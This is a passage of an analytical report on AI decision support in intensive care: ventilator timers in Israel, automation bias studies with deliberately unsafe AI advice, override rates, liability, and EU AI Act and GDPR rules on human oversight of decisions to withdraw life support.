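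In 2025 a judge allowed much the same for Michael Podolsky, who was 44 and could move only his eyes. According to Ynetnews' *ALS patient undergoes court-approved euthanasia at Sheba hospital*, his doctors had to ask him again whether he was sure, then sedate him and gradually lower the ventilator's oxygen and breathing rate. The judge considered this a reduction of treatment to the minimum, not an active disconnection. Podolsky's breathing muscles had failed, so the lower rate probably mattered more than the lower oxygen. Somebody had to turn the machine down by hand more than once, which hardly seems more passive than switching it off.

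### Whether stopping differs from not starting

Putting ventilators on timers makes sense only if stopping a ventilator is morally different from never starting it. Most Western bioethicists think it isn't. If two patients have the same illness, prospects and wishes, whatever justifies not putting one on a ventilator seems to justify taking the other off.

Allowing doctors to withhold a ventilator but not withdraw it can also shorten lives. Barilan imagines Roger, a 60-year-old man with a degenerative disease, who would try a ventilator if he could later change his mind. If he can't, he may refuse it and die sooner. A strict ban on withdrawal would also rule out time-limited trials for patients like Weiss, because her team could start the ventilator but not stop it on day five.

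The main objection concerns causation. In the debate that Gilbar and Karako-Eyal summarise, Franklin Miller, Robert Truog and Dan Brock argue that if a patient depends on a ventilator, turning it off kills her. Andrew McGee replies that the disease kills her and the doctor only removes a barrier. He imagines a doctor ventilating a patient by squeezing a bag. Deciding not to squeeze again is withholding the next breath, and he doesn't see why a motor should change that. This is a strong argument against giving moral weight to the fact that the machine runs continuously, but it doesn't show that the doctor may stop squeezing. Jonathan Glover points out that starving a child is an omission and still murder. Whether the doctor has a duty to continue matters more, and that depends on what the patient wants and whether the treatment benefits her.

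Withholding and withdrawing treatment do differ in practice. In the European study of very old patients described earlier, far more survived when doctors withheld treatment than when they withdrew it. Some patients turn out not to need the treatment that was withheld. But this is no reason to prefer withholding in general, because a doctor who stops after five days of treatment knows far more about the patient than one who refuses to start.

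Many clinicians still feel a difference between withholding treatment and withdrawing it. Gilbar and Karako-Eyal cite a North American survey of 600 doctors in which more than 40% found withholding more acceptable and about a quarter were more disturbed by withdrawing. In a later American study, around 60% found withdrawing harder, psychologically and ethically, yet 93% agreed that they should always respect a competent patient's request to withdraw. Most of those who found it harder therefore did not see that as a reason to refuse. Although the surveys are good evidence that withdrawing treatment burdens the person who does it, they are weak evidence that it is wrong.

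### Where the decision goes

Critics might call the timer trickery because it makes a withdrawal look like something else. Ravitsky compares it to a criminal trial, where a court may refuse tainted evidence even against a guilty defendant, and there is nothing deceitful about then looking for clean evidence. This reply works for someone who objects only to the procedure, but it won't satisfy someone who objects to being responsible for the death, because people still make every choice that leads to it.

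Clinicians choose to attach the timer and decide how long the session will last. They meet and decide not to extend it, a psychiatrist approves, and someone records the decision. Ravitsky also says that the patient must be under appropriate sedation when the ventilator stops, so a doctor or nurse has to prepare her for death at a known hour. Staff then have to let the timer's warnings pass without acting. The timer means that nobody has to switch off the ventilator by hand, but it adds several points at which someone must deliberately hold back.

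The timer may be unnecessary. Israeli hospitals have long used transport ventilators that run on the pressure in an oxygen tank and stop unless somebody replaces the tank. Steinberg lists connecting a patient to an oxygen tank among the options that religious law allows, but Barilan says the drafting committee never discussed these machines. Whether ending ventilation counts as an act can therefore depend on which ventilator the patient is on.

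Making the decision at a meeting a week or two in advance has some value, because it prevents staff from ending support on impulse and leaves a record of who agreed. The danger is that the meeting doesn't happen and the ventilator stops anyway.

### What silence should mean

If a hospital has 20 patients on timers with 24-hour sessions, staff must renew them 7,300 times a year. If they miss one renewal in a thousand despite the warnings, about seven patients a year lose life support by mistake. One-month sessions need only 240 renewals a year, which would mean about one such mistake every four years, but a patient who wants to stop may have to wait nearly a month. Halperin's specification describes three ways to extend a session and none to shorten it, so someone who accepted six more months and changed her mind after two weeks could have to wait more than five months.

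Halperin's version keeps the approval in the patient's notes, and the device cuts support whether or not the approval is there. An engineer could prevent the fatal mistakes by having the ventilator stop only if someone had already entered an approval, so that a forgotten patient would stay on full support. But entering the approval would be very like ordering the machine to switch off later, which is the act the timer exists to avoid.

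The Act's other rules favour continuing treatment. If the doctor learns that somebody has taken a dispute to the hospital's committee, or means to, he must keep the patient alive until it is resolved. So if Clara objected two hours before the cut-off and said she was going to the committee, the team would have to extend the session. But if she were stuck in traffic with her phone off, the ventilator would stop at the cut-off as if she had agreed. In the Tennessee referral system, oncologists' silence also counted as agreement, but only an appointment was at stake.

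For nearly all patients, then, treatment should continue if nobody acts, since a mistaken cut-off is much harder to correct than an unwanted day on a ventilator. Continuing by default can also harm patients, because a time-limited trial that nobody reviews can go on for weeks. Halperin's first three warnings would help with that, and a hospital could add them to any ventilator without connecting them to the controls. If the review hadn't happened by the end of the period, the alert could go to a more senior doctor.

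The exception would be a patient like those in Halperin's planned trial, who understands the timer, asks for it herself and would otherwise refuse ventilation. She may reasonably accept a small risk of a mistaken cut-off in return for more months of life. A surrogate shouldn't accept that risk for her if the law allows staff to stop the ventilator directly.

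## How doctors respond to safe and unsafe AI advice

Apart from self-adjusting ventilators and the Israeli timer, the systems described so far leave the last step to a doctor, who is supposed to notice when the program is wrong. Automation bias makes that harder. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on security software, summarises research showing that people make errors of commission when they follow bad automated advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the program didn't flag it. Anna Weiss's doctor would make an error of commission by agreeing with a program that wrongly recommended withdrawal, and an error of omission by overlooking an improvement in her lungs because no alert appeared.

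Nobody appears to have measured either mistake in real decisions to withdraw life support. In the closest experiments, intensive care doctors chose drug doses for sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

This research grew out of the AI Clinician, a program that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. Patients with sepsis often need intravenous fluids and vasopressors, and doctors disagree about how much of each to give. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) describes how the program sorts patients into 750 states by their vital signs and blood tests, and every four hours recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. It learned from old hospital records which combination was likely to give the best survival in each state. Critics objected that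 its advice often differed from what doctors thought sensible, and old records can't show what would have happened if somebody had followed it. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards as part of a safety check on the program, but by 2023 nobody had tested the program prospectively on patients.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would catch dangerous advice from such a system. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each worked through six cases in a simulated ward in London, with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the doctor chose doses for the next hour, saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise the doses. The doctor also said whether they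 would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had invented all the advice, which was safe in 152 of the 228 trials and unsafe in 76. One unsafe recommendation was a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure.

Doctors stopped 29% of the safe recommendations and 83% of the unsafe ones, so about 13 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. In roughly half of those 13 cases, the doctor had asked for a senior or second opinion. Counting those cases as stopped raises the share of unsafe recommendations stopped from 83% to 92%, but this assumes that the colleague would have rejected the advice, and the increase wasn't statistically significant.

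Asking for help was the most promising protection in the experiment. Requests for help rose from 40% before doctors saw any advice to 57% after they saw unsafe advice. Junior doctors asked far more often than senior ones (70% versus 28%), and when those requests were counted, they did about as well as the seniors. Colleagues could also make doctors' decisions worse. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both juniors, went from stopping the dangerous recommendation to accepting it.

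Several features of the experiment made bad advice easier to catch. The doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the researchers had told the doctors that the tool lacked prospective testing. They also asked the doctors every time whether the advice should be stopped, which ordinary hospital software doesn't do.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted how often doctors' gaze settled on the AI's screen. The 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking recordings averaged 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. The screen also showed four explanations, including the patient data that had influenced the recommendation most. Doctors didn't look at these appreciably more when the advice was unsafe (94 fixations per explanation versus 75), though the sample was too small to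 rule out a real difference. They also didn't look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient more often. They noticed that something was odd, but there was little sign that they investigated why. They rated the explanations as useful overall, but their rating of each one was unrelated to how much they had looked at it, so a staff survey isn't a reliable way for a hospital to find out whether explanations help doctors catch errors.

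### How a rejected recommendation can still change a dose

Whether a doctor accepts or rejects advice is a crude measure, because a doctor can reject a recommendation and still move towards it. Both papers therefore also use an influence score:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (recommended dose − initial dose)

Suppose a doctor plans to give the vasopressor noradrenaline at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the AI recommends 0.30, and the doctor settles on 0.15. The doctor has moved 0.05 of the 0.20 between the original plan and the AI's recommendation, so the influence score is 0.25. A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely.

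The same influence score can correspond to very different doses for the patient. If the AI had recommended 0.90 and the doctor had again moved a quarter of the way towards it, the patient would have received 0.30, three times the original dose. In the London experiment, influence didn't differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses, however, shifted less after unsafe advice.

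A prognosis could influence a doctor in the same way. If a doctor puts Weiss's chance of survival at 40%, sees a program's estimate of 10% and then tells Weiss's daughter Clara 30%, the influence is a third, because the doctor has moved 10 points across a 30-point gap. Even if the doctor rejected the program's recommendation to withdraw life support, Clara would still be deciding on a gloomier forecast.

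### Ignoring, relying, considering and negotiating

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients drawn from real records. For three of the patients, the clinicians saw advice from a version of the AI Clinician. The researchers chose moments when the program's advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

Seven participants ignored the advice throughout. Two relied on it, accepting at least part of it every time. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, usually depending on how sure they already were. The other twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the vasopressor but adding fluid, or by agreeing with the plan but waiting an hour or two. Explanations made clinicians more confident without changing how often they agreed with the program. Eleven said they would want more information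 from the bedside, such as whether raising the patient's legs improved the circulation. Gathering that information is a better response to a doubtful recommendation than rereading the screen, but it takes time.

Negotiation may protect doctors from bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases and advice from a newer program. The program had done well on old records overall but worse on complex patients. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

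| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The improvement from 47.1% to 56.3% wasn't statistically significant, so the safest interpretation is that the advice, which was mostly poor, did no harm on average. Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often chose a similar treatment, with slightly more or less fluid or vasopressor, and those choices were much better than the ones further from the recommendation. But they also chose the exact recommendation more often than unaided physicians would have (26.8% versus 8.0%), and the increase was about as large for bad advice as for good.

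The researchers had expected the less directive formats to protect physicians' independence, but physicians did significantly worse with a list of options to avoid than with a single recommendation. A few said that advice had made them think harder, and one felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". The worse results with the list should worry hospitals that count on softer wording as a safeguard. Thoral and colleagues show percentages instead of a recommendation, which is different from listing options, but nobody has shown that percentages leave doctors more independent.

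Withdrawal also leaves less room to negotiate. Weiss's doctor could answer a recommendation to withdraw by proposing two more days of treatment, or by stopping dialysis while keeping the ventilator, but the breathing tube can't be partly removed.

### Whether experience or training protects doctors

Experience helps doctors resist wrong AI advice, but how much depends on the task. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

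The experiment shows that experts can be misled, but its figures may not carry over to ordinary radiology, let alone to intensive care. The suggestions did not come from a real AI. The researchers made the first ten correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. No patient's treatment depended on the answers. The radiologists also judged ambiguous images alone, whereas several people usually discuss withdrawing life support over a period of days.

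Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%. The share stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers, though each group made only 30 readings with the AI and 30 without. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct first judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger, which matters in a unit where one doctor may have two dozen patients to see.

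Errors of omission get less attention. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same scans with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. If doctors similarly treat a missing alert as reassurance, a program that only flags deterioration could make them slower to notice other problems.

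General training in AI may not be enough either. Sánchez also reports a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned worse than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

### What override rates can show

Hospitals can easily count how often doctors override a program, and the rates vary widely. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covers 50 studies, but only four reported override rates for alerts, which ranged from 12% to 38%. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 live alerts about painkillers that might not suit a patient's genes. The rate was 4% in emergency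 care and 52% in family and internal medicine. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports an override rate of 59.6% for 1,243 live alerts about blood pressure in kidney disease.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates for ordinary medication alerts can exceed 90%, and warns that false alarms make overriding a habit, so doctors also miss the alerts that matter. One study cited in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found that critical care patients generate about 100 alerts a day, and a warning about life support would have to compete with those for doctors' attention.

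Doctors might override a program's advice often because they are inattentive, or because they are carefully rejecting a bad program. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists innocent reasons for an override, including duplicate messages and exceptions the doctor already knows about. If doctors rarely override the advice, the program might be excellent, or they might be approving whatever it produces.

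Even a moderate override rate is little proof that doctors can tell unsafe recommendations from safe ones. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them unsafe. Doctors who perform like those in London will override 83 of the unsafe recommendations and 261 of the 900 safe ones, or about 34% overall. Doctors who override 34% at random will have the same rate, but they will let about 66 unsafe recommendations through instead of 17.

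Doctors can also make a mistake by overriding the AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians recorded a diagnosis from an image, then saw the AI's. They disagreed with the AI in 499 cases and accepted its diagnosis in 79.2% of them. Their final diagnosis was right in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted the AI's and in 31.7% of those where they didn't. A rule that rewarded these clinicians for rejecting the AI's diagnosis would have harmed patients.

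A better measure separates cases where the program is right from cases where it is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, made this comparison with 46 physicians who answered questions about skin disease, then saw a language model's answer and its sources. The physicians switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. They corrected 110 errors and abandoned 23 correct answers. They kept a correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

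Calculating those two rates requires knowing which advice was correct, and after a withdrawal this is usually unknown. A hospital could count how often its doctors agreed with a withdrawal program, but it could not tell from its own records how many of the program's errors they had caught. It could learn more by giving staff simulated cases, some with deliberately bad advice.

### Liability and the incentive to agree

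Doctors may also agree with a program because they expect agreement to protect them in court. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it would. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice to use either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. American and German adults acted as jurors, and German physicians acted as the medical experts that German courts rely on. Both groups rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

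| Who judged | Standard advice, accepted | Standard advice, rejected | Non-standard advice, accepted | Non-standard advice, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.5 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |

All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the advice was non-standard, their ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent, meaning that any difference was no more than medium-sized. In the two middle columns, the doctor gave the non-standard dose. American adults and German physicians, but not German adults, judged that dose significantly more reasonable when the AI had recommended it.

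The researchers present this as good news, because fear of lawsuits needn't stop doctors from using AI. It is less welcome if doctors are supposed to check the program's advice, because a doctor who expects criticism mainly for disagreeing has a reason to agree, particularly when the advice looks like standard practice. The experiment used one invented cancer case, and a court would hear far more evidence. Withdrawing life support also has no equivalent of a standard dose, since practice varies so much between hospitals. But if a doctor withdrew life support against a program's advice, the patient would probably die and the record would show the disagreement. That could make doctors more reluctant to overrule a program that favours treatment than one that favours stopping.

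Such cases may soon reach the courts. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by Daniel Sokol reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

### From doses to withdrawal

The sepsis experiments probably overstate how well doctors would catch a wrong recommendation to stop life support. Doctors who prescribe a drug every day can recognize an extreme dose, but a mistaken recommendation to withdraw life support looks much like a sound one because both concern very sick patients with a poor outlook. Doctors can also usually detect a wrong dose from the patient's blood pressure response, but they seldom discover that a withdrawal was mistaken.

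In other ways doctors should do better, because nurses, colleagues and relatives take part in the decision and any of them may object. Many doctors will also be slower to defer to a program about a patient's death than about a drip rate. The oncologists described earlier hardly changed their recommendations after seeing a forecast, though most had little reason to change them.

Researchers could test how often intensive care doctors defer to the Amsterdam percentage, without risk to any patient, by showing it to them with invented cases and sometimes shifting it up or down at random by 30 points. They would then count the share of doctors whose judgments shifted with the false figure.

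### Three ways to keep the doctor's judgement independent

The easiest safeguard is to have doctors record their own view before they see the program's output. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, and it doesn't seem to make doctors ignore good advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians answered questions about a patient with chest pain, then saw advice from GPT-4 and revised their answers. Accuracy rose by 18 percentage points whether the patient was a white man or a Black woman.

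But the doctors in London had also chosen a dose first, and they still missed 17% of the unsafe advice. The physicians who gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support the model had also answered first. None of these studies included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much worse the results would have been. A 2026 diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), tested the AI as both first and second opinion. Both orders beat conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

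Having doctors record their own view before they see the program's answer is useful even if it doesn't prevent deference, because the record shows whether they changed course afterward. Weiss's doctor could write down her chance of getting home, what Clara has said about her wishes, and whether to continue life support. The software would have to hide its forecast until then, which can't work if a mortality score is already visible on the ward's patient list.

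A second reviewer costs more but can catch mistakes that the first doctor and the program share, such as overlooking sedation that hasn't worn off. If two reviewers each miss 17% of unsafe recommendations and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 3%. If the second defers to the first in half of cases, both will miss 10%. Real reviewers read the same chart and trained in similar hospitals, so their errors will overlap even when neither defers. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which wrong advice misled physicians about as much when it supposedly came from a human expert as when it came from an AI. The second doctor should therefore examine the patient and reach a view before learning what the program or the first doctor concluded. At night that might mean waiting until morning, which is usually acceptable for a withdrawal if the patient is comfortable.

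Requiring doctors to give reasons for overrides is the weakest of these safeguards when hospitals use it alone. The kidney disease alert made doctors pick a reason from a list each time they overrode it. The most common reasons were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss it with the patient, but the list couldn't show whether they did. The free-text comments were more informative, for example that a patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug.

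Such systems also tend to prompt doctors for a reason only when they disagree, which makes agreeing quicker. A system that advises on withdrawing life support should prompt for a reason either way. Sokol recommends that doctors be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation without relying on the fact that the system made it. For Weiss, "high predicted mortality" would not meet that standard. An acceptable reason would be "No improvement in her lungs after five days of full treatment, and her daughter believes she would refuse life in a nursing home", and a colleague could check both parts before anyone touched the ventilator.

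## What the law requires of the human in charge

A hospital could ask Anna Weiss's doctor for reasons that a colleague can check, but it is less clear that any law would require the hospital to ask. Suppose a company trains an AI tool on old hospital records and sells it. Every morning the tool reads Weiss's record, estimates her chance of getting home, and advises withdrawing life support if that chance is below 5%. Her doctor reads the advice, talks to Weiss's daughter Clara, and signs any order. The tool can't enter orders or change the ventilator, so it reaches level three of the five levels of software involvement.

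The rules on who may decide for Weiss apply whether or not the hospital buys the tool. Device, data protection and discrimination law add further duties. But as of December 2026, the European rules on human oversight of such tools haven't started to apply, and American device law may not cover the tool.

### When the European Union treats a tool as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, reserves most of its safeguards for systems it classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's current text. An AI medical device is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Annex III of the Act also lists uses that are high-risk in their own right.

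The invented tool would almost certainly be a medical device, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software meant for prediction or prognosis. If software informs treatment decisions that could cause death, the regulation puts it in the strictest class, which always needs an outside assessment. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that only a narrow group of devices could avoid the high-risk label, such as some that manufacturers may certify themselves. However, a hospital that builds a tool for its own patients can skip the outside assessment under certain conditions, which might also exempt the tool from the high-risk label.

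Much of what the Act requires depends on the purpose the company states in its instructions and marketing. The company could sell the same model as an aid for planning family meetings, and doctors could still use its number to help decide about a ventilator, as they do with the ICH score. The Act requires companies to consider misuse they can reasonably foresee, which surely includes this. A hospital can also take on a manufacturer's duties by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, such as by setting up a general-purpose language model to advise on withdrawal.

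Some of the programs described earlier could fall outside the high-risk rules. A program that predicts what Weiss would want doesn't predict the course of a disease, so its maker could argue that it isn't a medical device, and Annex III doesn't obviously cover it either. Software that only follows rules people wrote isn't AI under the Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. A program that applied New York's ventilator chart probably wouldn't count as AI, although its use could lead to a patient being taken off her ventilator.

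Annex III lists emergency triage systems for patients. A program that ranks people arriving at an emergency department clearly fits this description, but one that reallocates ventilators among patients already in intensive care is less clearly covered. Makers of Annex III systems can avoid the high-risk rules if the system only does preparatory work, but not if it profiles people. In EU law, profiling includes automated predictions about someone's health, so a triage program could hardly use this exception.

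The two kinds of system carry different duties towards patients.

| | Tool that advises withdrawal | Emergency triage system |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | Medical device that needs an outside assessment | Named in Annex III |
| When the rules start | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight | Required | Required |
| Telling patients that AI is involved | Not required by the Act | Required |
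| Assessing effects on fundamental rights before use | Not required by the Act | Required of public hospitals and private ones providing public services |

A hospital would therefore have to tell Weiss that AI had helped to rank her in the emergency queue, but the Act wouldn't make it tell Clara that AI had advised withdrawing her mother's life support. Other laws on informing patients and families might. The European Commission may be able to correct this odd result, because it can add uses to Annex III within the areas already listed. When it does so, it must consider how much people depend on the outcome and whether anyone can reverse it, and few decisions would rank higher on either count than withdrawing life support.

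### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to notice when it behaves unexpectedly. For Weiss's doctor, the most important limitation is that the records the tool learned from may contain self-fulfilling prophecies. The Act also requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. For a woman of 82, the tool's accuracy for patients like her could matter more than its overall accuracy.

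Article 14 names automation bias and singles out systems that give people recommendations, but it requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output. A company might meet this requirement with a warning on the screen and a page in the manual. Awareness seems to offer limited protection, since wrong suggestions misled even the physicians who had taken a course on AI.

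Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to stop the system in a safe state. The power to reverse an output is of little use once the breathing tube has been removed. The invented tool is easy to stop safely, because Weiss's treatment continues if somebody switches the software off. For software that controls a ventilator, a safe state has to mean that support continues. The Israeli timer would have ended support unless somebody intervened.

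The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This would rule out leaving oversight to a junior doctor who isn't allowed to disagree with the tool. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to examine the patient, though the Act doesn't define the term.

These requirements all concern what the overseer is able to do. Neither article requires Weiss's doctor to examine her, form a view before seeing the score or write down a reason for agreeing. A doctor who could have rejected the advice but accepted it in two seconds might satisfy the AI Act, though probably not the professional standards described earlier.

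The Act demands more of systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. No such rule covers life support. Legislators may have left it out because medicine has its own customs for serious decisions, but the British guidance makes a second opinion compulsory only when there is serious disagreement. Extending the two-person rule to AI advice on withdrawal would take about an hour of a second doctor's time. Separate confirmation would be the most valuable part of the rule, since a second doctor who merely defers to the first adds little.

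Other articles deal with errors that the overseer can't see. Companies must examine training data for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. They must also reduce the risk of such feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. A mortality model that learns from deaths it helped to cause is a fair example of such a loop, though the Act doesn't mention it.

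Its rules on incidents would work less well. A hospital must report serious incidents, including malfunctions that lead indirectly to a death. But if the tool wrongly gives Weiss a 3% chance and her team stops treatment, Weiss dies as everyone expected, and nobody has an obvious reason to report anything. The hospital must keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If Clara asks a year later why the tool advised stopping, the log may no longer exist.

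De Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, describe AI as having no legal autonomy, so existing law still determines who is responsible, depending partly on the degree of human oversight. A company that built every control Article 14 requires would be well placed to argue that the doctor should have used them.

### What applies in December 2026

Weiss's hospital doesn't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for medical devices. The EU then passed amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postponed the rules to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for devices. The European Parliament and Council of the EU say in the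 preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that this was because technical standards were late and there were delays in setting up national bodies to assess and supervise these systems.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that Annex III systems already on the market when the rules start must comply only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. Some hospitals could therefore run an old triage program for years without the new safeguards, including the duty to tell patients about it.

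The Medical Device Regulation already requires the company to have the tool assessed before selling it. The AI Act's general duty on AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly, also applies now. Hospitals and companies originally had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but since the Omnibus they only have to take measures to support its development.

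Article 14 may never apply directly to the tool. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. As Simmons & Simmons explain in *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted further legislation. Manufacturers want this change because they would otherwise have to satisfy two sets of rules that overlap on matters such as risk management. Their complaint is reasonable, but human oversight is the requirement that device law would most need to adopt explicitly.

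The EU rejected a similar change when it negotiated the Omnibus, and this one isn't law. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote in December on simplifying the device rules. The member states would also have to agree, and their officials began going through the proposal article by article in March.

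### When a score is itself the decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a ventilator is significant, but Weiss's doctor signs the order, so at first sight the decision isn't solely automated.

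A ruling about credit scores makes this less certain. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sends it to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. The agency answered only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. A German court had found that banks refused nearly every consumer loan when the score was too low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because the agency could deny having decided anything while the bank couldn't explain the score.

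A mortality score could qualify under the same reasoning, but only if doctors used it in much the same way. The judgment concerned contracts and a separate company that produced the score, so a court would first have to extend the judgment to treatment decisions in a hospital. The court would then need evidence of how strongly the doctors relied on the mortality score.

Doctors' agreement with a program wouldn't prove that they relied on it. In the invented cardiac arrest example, doctors stopped treatment in nine out of ten flagged patients, which resembles the banks' behaviour, but they might have reached the same view of most of those patients without the program. Doctors like those in the London simulation, who rejected most of the unsafe advice, would be hard to compare with the banks.

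The best evidence would be the record proposed earlier, of each doctor's view before seeing the score. If Weiss's doctor wrote "continue for three more days", then saw a score of 3% and recommended withdrawal without learning anything else, the score probably changed the doctor's mind. Keeping such records would protect the hospital as well as its patients, unless the records showed that its doctors routinely deferred to the score.

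Clara's role complicates the comparison. A bank clerk who follows a score is the only person between the score and the refusal, whereas Weiss's doctor has to talk to Clara, and the nurses may object. If Clara has a real say, the decision is hard to describe as solely automated. The argument for applying Article 22 is stronger where doctors may stop futile treatment without the family's consent, as in the Netherlands, particularly if the score is the main evidence of futility.

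European data protection authorities had already said in guidance that a decision still falls under Article 22 if human involvement is only a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This comes closer than Article 14 to requiring an actual review. A doctor who signs withdrawal orders without opening the chart could fail this test even if the SCHUFA ruling does not apply to hospitals.

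If Article 22 did apply, the hospital could base an automated decision on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and either route would require suitable safeguards. Weiss is sedated and can't consent. Unless its country had passed such a law, the hospital would have to stop using the score in this way.

The GDPR also protects only the living, although countries may make their own rules about dead people's data. While Weiss is alive, someone with authority to represent her could object to an automated decision and ask for meaningful information about its logic. That right may be gone forty minutes after the tube comes out. A borrower who is refused credit can spend years taking a credit agency to court, as the woman in the SCHUFA case did, but a patient on life support needs the protection to work before the withdrawal.

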